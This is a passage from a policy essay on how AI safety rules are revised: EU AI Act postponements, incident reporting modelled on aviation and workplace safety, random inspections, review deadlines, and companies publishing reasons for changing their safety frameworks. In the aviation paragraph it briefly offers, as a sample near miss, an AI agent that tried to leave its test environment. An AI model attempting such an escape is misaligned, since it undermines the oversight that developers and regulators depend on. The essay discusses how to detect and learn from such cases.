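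Delay doesn't by itself improve the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules can share that criticism. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

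The same regulation banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans have applied since December 2, 2026, less than five months after the date of the regulation. The EU can evidently tighten its rules quickly when the harm is obvious and a ban needs little technical detail, but rules on how to test hiring software need much more preparation.

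### What regulators learn from incidents

Incident reports can correct a framework if there are enough of them. Black and Baldwin describe how the Health and Safety Executive used employers' reports of "slips and trips". These injuries are so common that officials could see which industries and circumstances produced them, then compare the numbers before and after a change in policy. Injuries might decline for other reasons, but the method gives inspectors regular evidence about their own work.

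Serious AI incidents are rare and differ from one another, so nobody can yet study them this way. The reporting systems are also very new, and California's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. The clearest lessons so far have affected the companies' own rules, as with OpenAI's promised revision. Governments have also begun to consider cross-border warnings. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which could help in an emergency but is less suited to showing which safeguards work.

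Punishment can make incident reports less informative. Black and Baldwin repeat an Australian lawyer's joke that firms answer questions from one of the country's two financial regulators, which supervises closely but rarely prosecutes, and call their lawyers when the other one asks. This is only an anecdote, but American AI companies face a similar choice. California has already sued OpenAI over the July break-in, so the next developer to write an incident report will probably have lawyers check every sentence.

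Aviation regulators have dealt with this by separating incident reporting from enforcement. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules, and they receive limited protection from penalties in return. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could collect reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Near misses are more common than disasters, so officials would have more to learn from.

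### Inspections without a checklist

The Hampton Review recommended that regulators always include a small element of random inspection to check their risk assessments. Black and Baldwin add that inspectors must depart from the normal framework during these visits. An inspector who visits a plant at random but tests only for twenty listed substances will still miss a solvent that isn't on the list.

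In AI, this means giving some evaluators time and access without a fixed list of questions. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic could work this way if they are allowed to investigate anything that looks strange in the company's records. Many such searches will find nothing, and managers will be tempted to cut them before other work.

Inspectors also need somewhere to report their suspicions. After the financial crisis had begun, Canada's banking supervisor set up an emerging-risks committee, in which front-line supervisors and senior managers identified new dangers and assessed how they would affect the banks. The committee was created too late to explain why Canadian banks did well, but its design is sensible because it brings together the people who notice problems and the people who can change the framework. An AI company's committee should include the staff who read user complaints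 and monitoring alerts and the specialists who wrote the thresholds.

### Review dates and public reasons

Fixed review dates force an organisation to reconsider its framework even if nobody has complained about it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. It also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Those updates could help correct outdated computing thresholds.

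The European postponement and Anthropic's missed deadline show that deadlines are weak because people move them when the work isn't ready. A rule about what happens in the meantime would help. For example, a company could keep its stricter safeguards until a biological trial was complete, so that delay would never lighten its obligations. The EU could also have required employers to keep basic records of their hiring software's decisions until the standards were ready.

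When a company publishes its reasons for changing a rule, outsiders can more easily tell whether it learned something or just found the old rule inconvenient. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a list of the differences. This is better than silence, but the reasons vary in quality. The July note explains in detail which case the new threshold excludes and why. The May note on novel weapons says only that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern", an aim too general to dispute.

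A useful explanation would also state whether any current or planned model would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Readers could then examine the company's reasons more closely if the change had a practical effect, and would have little cause for suspicion if it didn't. An embedded evaluator should confirm the answer, because outsiders would otherwise have to trust the company, and GovAI points out that Anthropic's new reports largely rely on self-reporting.

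California already requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their legally required framework. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has also written a second framework with the new laws in mind. This requirement therefore seems to cover the legal documents but not necessarily the voluntary policies, which contain many of the companies' more ambitious commitments. Legislators could extend it to any published safety policy without dictating its contents.
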